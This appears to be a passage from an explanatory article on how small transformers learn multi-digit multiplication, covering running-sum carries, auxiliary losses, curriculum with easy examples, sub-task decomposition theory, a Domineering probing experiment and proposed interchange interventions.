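$$\hat c_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \Big\lfloor \frac{\hat c_{k-1}}{10} \Big\rfloor.$$

Its last digit is the answer's digit in that column, and the rest carries over to the next column. For 47 × 68:

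| Column | Products | Carried in | Running sum | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| units | 7 × 8 = 56 | 0 | 56 | 6 |
| tens | 4 × 8 + 7 × 6 = 74 | 5 | 79 | 9 |
| hundreds | 4 × 6 = 24 | 7 | 31 | 1 |
| thousands | none | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The answer is 3196. When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the fourth column from the right depends on four products of its own and, through the carry, on six more from the three columns to its right.

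### Storing products and reading them later

Bai and colleagues changed one digit of the question at a time and measured the effect on the network's score for each digit of the answer. In the successful network, each answer digit depended on all the question digits that it should. In the failed network, the middle digits of the answer didn't depend on some of the earlier digits of the question. Linear probes also predicted the running sum much more accurately from the successful network than from the failed one.

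The attention patterns suggest how the successful network does it. In the first layer, each head mostly attends to just two digits, one from each factor, and the network stores the result at the current position. In the second layer, the heads attend to the positions that hold the pairs needed for the current answer digit. For example, the third digit of the answer depends on a₂b₀, a₁b₁ and a₀b₂. The network stores a₂b₀ at the position of b₀ and the other two at the position of b₂, and second-layer heads attend to both positions when it writes that digit.

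It is less clear that the network stores products rather than pairs of digits. Bai and colleagues show that a head's output is roughly

$$\alpha A_i + (1-\alpha) B_j,$$

where Aᵢ depends only on one digit and Bⱼ only on the other. This sum records which two digits the head attended to, but it doesn't multiply them. The MLP after the attention heads could do that, but Bai and colleagues don't test whether it does. Shalev Merin's question about whether a network has copied, mixed or computed a value applies here too.

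The successful network also arranges the ten digits in a regular shape, with the even digits on one pentagon and the odd digits on another. Six wave components of the kind networks use for modular addition reproduce its final activations with a median R² of 0.99. Random numbers would score about 0.56, because six components can fit much of any list of ten numbers. The failed network has no obvious pattern of this kind.

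### Adding a loss for the running sum

Bai and colleagues then tried to teach the running sum directly, without any written steps. They attached a linear predictor to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained the network on the combined loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}} + \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{2}\sum_{h=1}^{2}\ \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\big(z_k^h-\hat c_k\big)^2,$$

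where z is a predictor's estimate of the running sum and λ sets the weight of this extra term. Researchers call such a term an auxiliary loss.

| Training | Layers | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 2 | under 1% |
| ordinary | 12 | under 1% |
| implicit chain of thought | 2 | 100% |
| with the running-sum loss | 2 | 99% |

Under ordinary training, the network learned the two lowest digits and the highest digit quickly, and the third-lowest later. It never learned the four digits in between, although they were the only remaining source of loss. With the extra term, it learned the outer digits first and then worked inwards.

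Bai and colleagues describe the failure as a local optimum, a state that no small change to the weights improves, in which the network lacks the connections between distant digits. The staircase theory suggests why it might get stuck there. Take the fourth column, leave out the carry, and suppose that every digit is random. The table shows how well a network could do if it knew only some of the column's four products:

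| Products known | Best accuracy on the answer digit | Error left in the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.7% | 100% |
| 1 | 11.6% | 75% |
| 2 | 14.5% | 50% |
| 3 | 27.0% | 25% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% |

Learning the first product raises accuracy on the answer digit by less than one percentage point, because the missing products can still change that digit to almost anything. But it removes a quarter of the squared error in the sum. A loss on the running sum therefore falls with each product the network learns, while a loss on the answer digit barely falls until the network has nearly all of them. This is only an analogy with the theory, which doesn't cover transformers or inputs with ten values, but it fits the order in which the network learned the digits.

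### More easy examples

In an earlier study, *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) got transformers to multiply five-digit numbers without a loss on the running sum. They began with one-layer networks and varied how many digits of the second factor could be nonzero. With one such digit, the network got the fifth digit of the answer right 99.8% of the time. With two, accuracy fell to 20.8%, and with three to 10.9%, which is hardly better than guessing. More products overlap in each column as the second factor gets longer, so accuracy would fall this way if single products are easy to learn and sums of several are hard. A single layer may also be too small, which is how Qiu and colleagues explain the drop.

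They then combined more layers, answers with the lowest digit first, and a larger share of easy examples, in which only one digit of the second factor can be nonzero.

| Changes | Whole answers right |
|---|---|
| none | 0% |
| more layers | 1.6% |
| more layers, lowest digit first | 8.7% |
| more layers, easy examples | 64.9% |
| all three | 99.9% |

Easy examples alone didn't help a one-layer network, but they helped a deeper one a lot. In an easy example, each column contains only one product, so learning that product immediately improves the answer. The network can later reuse it in harder examples. Without easy examples, the network trained on full multiplication did badly even on one-digit multipliers, so it hadn't learned the basic products either. Too many easy examples also hurt, because they left too few hard ones in the training data.

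It is uncertain how far making a model larger, on its own, could replace such help. Bai and colleagues cite a 2-billion-parameter model that scored 95% on multiplication, but Qiu and colleagues say its developers taught it step by step.

### Having the network write the steps

Researchers can also train a network to write its intermediate results. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) cite an experiment in which this raised accuracy on eight-digit addition from about 35% to over 99%. They also prove that this training can make an otherwise unlearnable problem learnable.

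Their main example is again parity, now with d bits, an unknown half of which determine the answer. The network first has to output the parity of each pair of relevant bits, then combine these parities two at a time until one is left. If the relevant bits are 1, 0, 1 and 1, the pairs have parities 1 and 0, which combine to give the answer 1. Each intermediate label depends on only two earlier values, while the final answer depends on d/2 bits.

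With these labels, a simple recurrent network can reach any desired accuracy in a number of training steps that grows only polynomially with d, while gradient-based training without them is inefficient. During training, the network receives the correct earlier results at each step, but afterwards it has to use its own, which may be wrong. Wies and colleagues show that the chance of a wrong final answer is still at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps, measured with correct earlier results. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.01% per step, the final answer is wrong at most 1% of the time.

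The general theorem applies to every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, if the training data includes enough intermediate results and each depends on only a fixed number of earlier ones. Without intermediate labels, under standard assumptions from cryptography, no polynomial-time learning method does noticeably better than guessing on some of these problems. Parity isn't one of these hard problems, because ordinary algebra can find the relevant bits if the labels contain no errors.

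The theorem assumes very wide networks and training that changes only the recurrent weights. Writing the labels also requires someone who knows the right steps. These helpers are part of the network's output, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a network could later compute them internally, as Bai and colleagues' network apparently did after the written steps disappeared.

### A helper that mostly faded

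A small experiment with the board game Domineering tested whether a network keeps a helper once training no longer requires it. Players take turns placing dominoes, one vertically and the other horizontally, until someone can't move. The experimenter trained a small network to evaluate positions and choose moves on a 16 × 16 board. As an auxiliary task, the network also had to predict, for each of 16 regions, how many more vertical than horizontal moves were legal there.

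The experimenter then copied this network into the first three layers of a larger one and trained the larger network on the game alone. The added parts of those layers initially contributed nothing, so they couldn't disturb what the small network had learned.

After training, a linear probe on the third layer explained about 33% of the variation in the regional differences. In large networks that had started from random weights, it explained about 28%. The gap was still shrinking, and three runs of each kind weren't enough to tell whether it would disappear. The experiment also didn't test whether the network used these values.

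Implicit chain-of-thought training also removes the intermediate steps it first provides, but the multiplication network still needs the information in those steps to get the answer right. The difference between vertical and horizontal moves in a region may matter much less for choosing a move. If so, an auxiliary task can lead a network to learn a helper, but the network will keep it only if it remains useful for the main task.

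### Is the supplied helper the one that other networks use?

In the multiplication experiments, adding a loss for the running sum was enough to help one small network learn. That doesn't show that every network that multiplies well must compute this sum. Qiu and colleagues' network got 99.9% of its answers right without such a loss. It might compute the same sum anyway, or it might combine the products some other way. Their detailed analysis of attention covers only one-digit multipliers, so it doesn't settle the question.

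Even the two networks that Bai and colleagues trained successfully differ. Both attend to pairs of digits in the first layer, but the one trained with the running-sum loss also has a second-layer head that attends to all the necessary digits at once. It would not be surprising if a probe found the running sum in that network, since the researchers trained two of its heads to make the sum linearly readable.

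The loss may also help simply because the heads must attend to the right digits to predict the running sum. That attention might be all the network was missing. A useful control would be an auxiliary loss for a different quantity that depends on the same digits, such as their plain total. If the network then learned to multiply equally well, the content of the helper would matter less than the attention it encourages. Bai and colleagues don't report such a control.

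For the network trained with implicit chain of thought, an interchange intervention would be more informative than another probe. Suppose a similar network multiplies two-digit numbers. The running sum for the tens column is 79 in 47 × 68 and 10 in 21 × 43. Researchers could replace the 79 in the first problem with the 10 from the second. If the network uses the copied value for both the digit and the carry, the answer should change from 3196 to 2506. If it uses the value only for the digit and recomputes the carry from the original factors, the answer should be 3106. If the answer stays at 3196, the network doesn't use the value at that position, however accurately a probe can read it.
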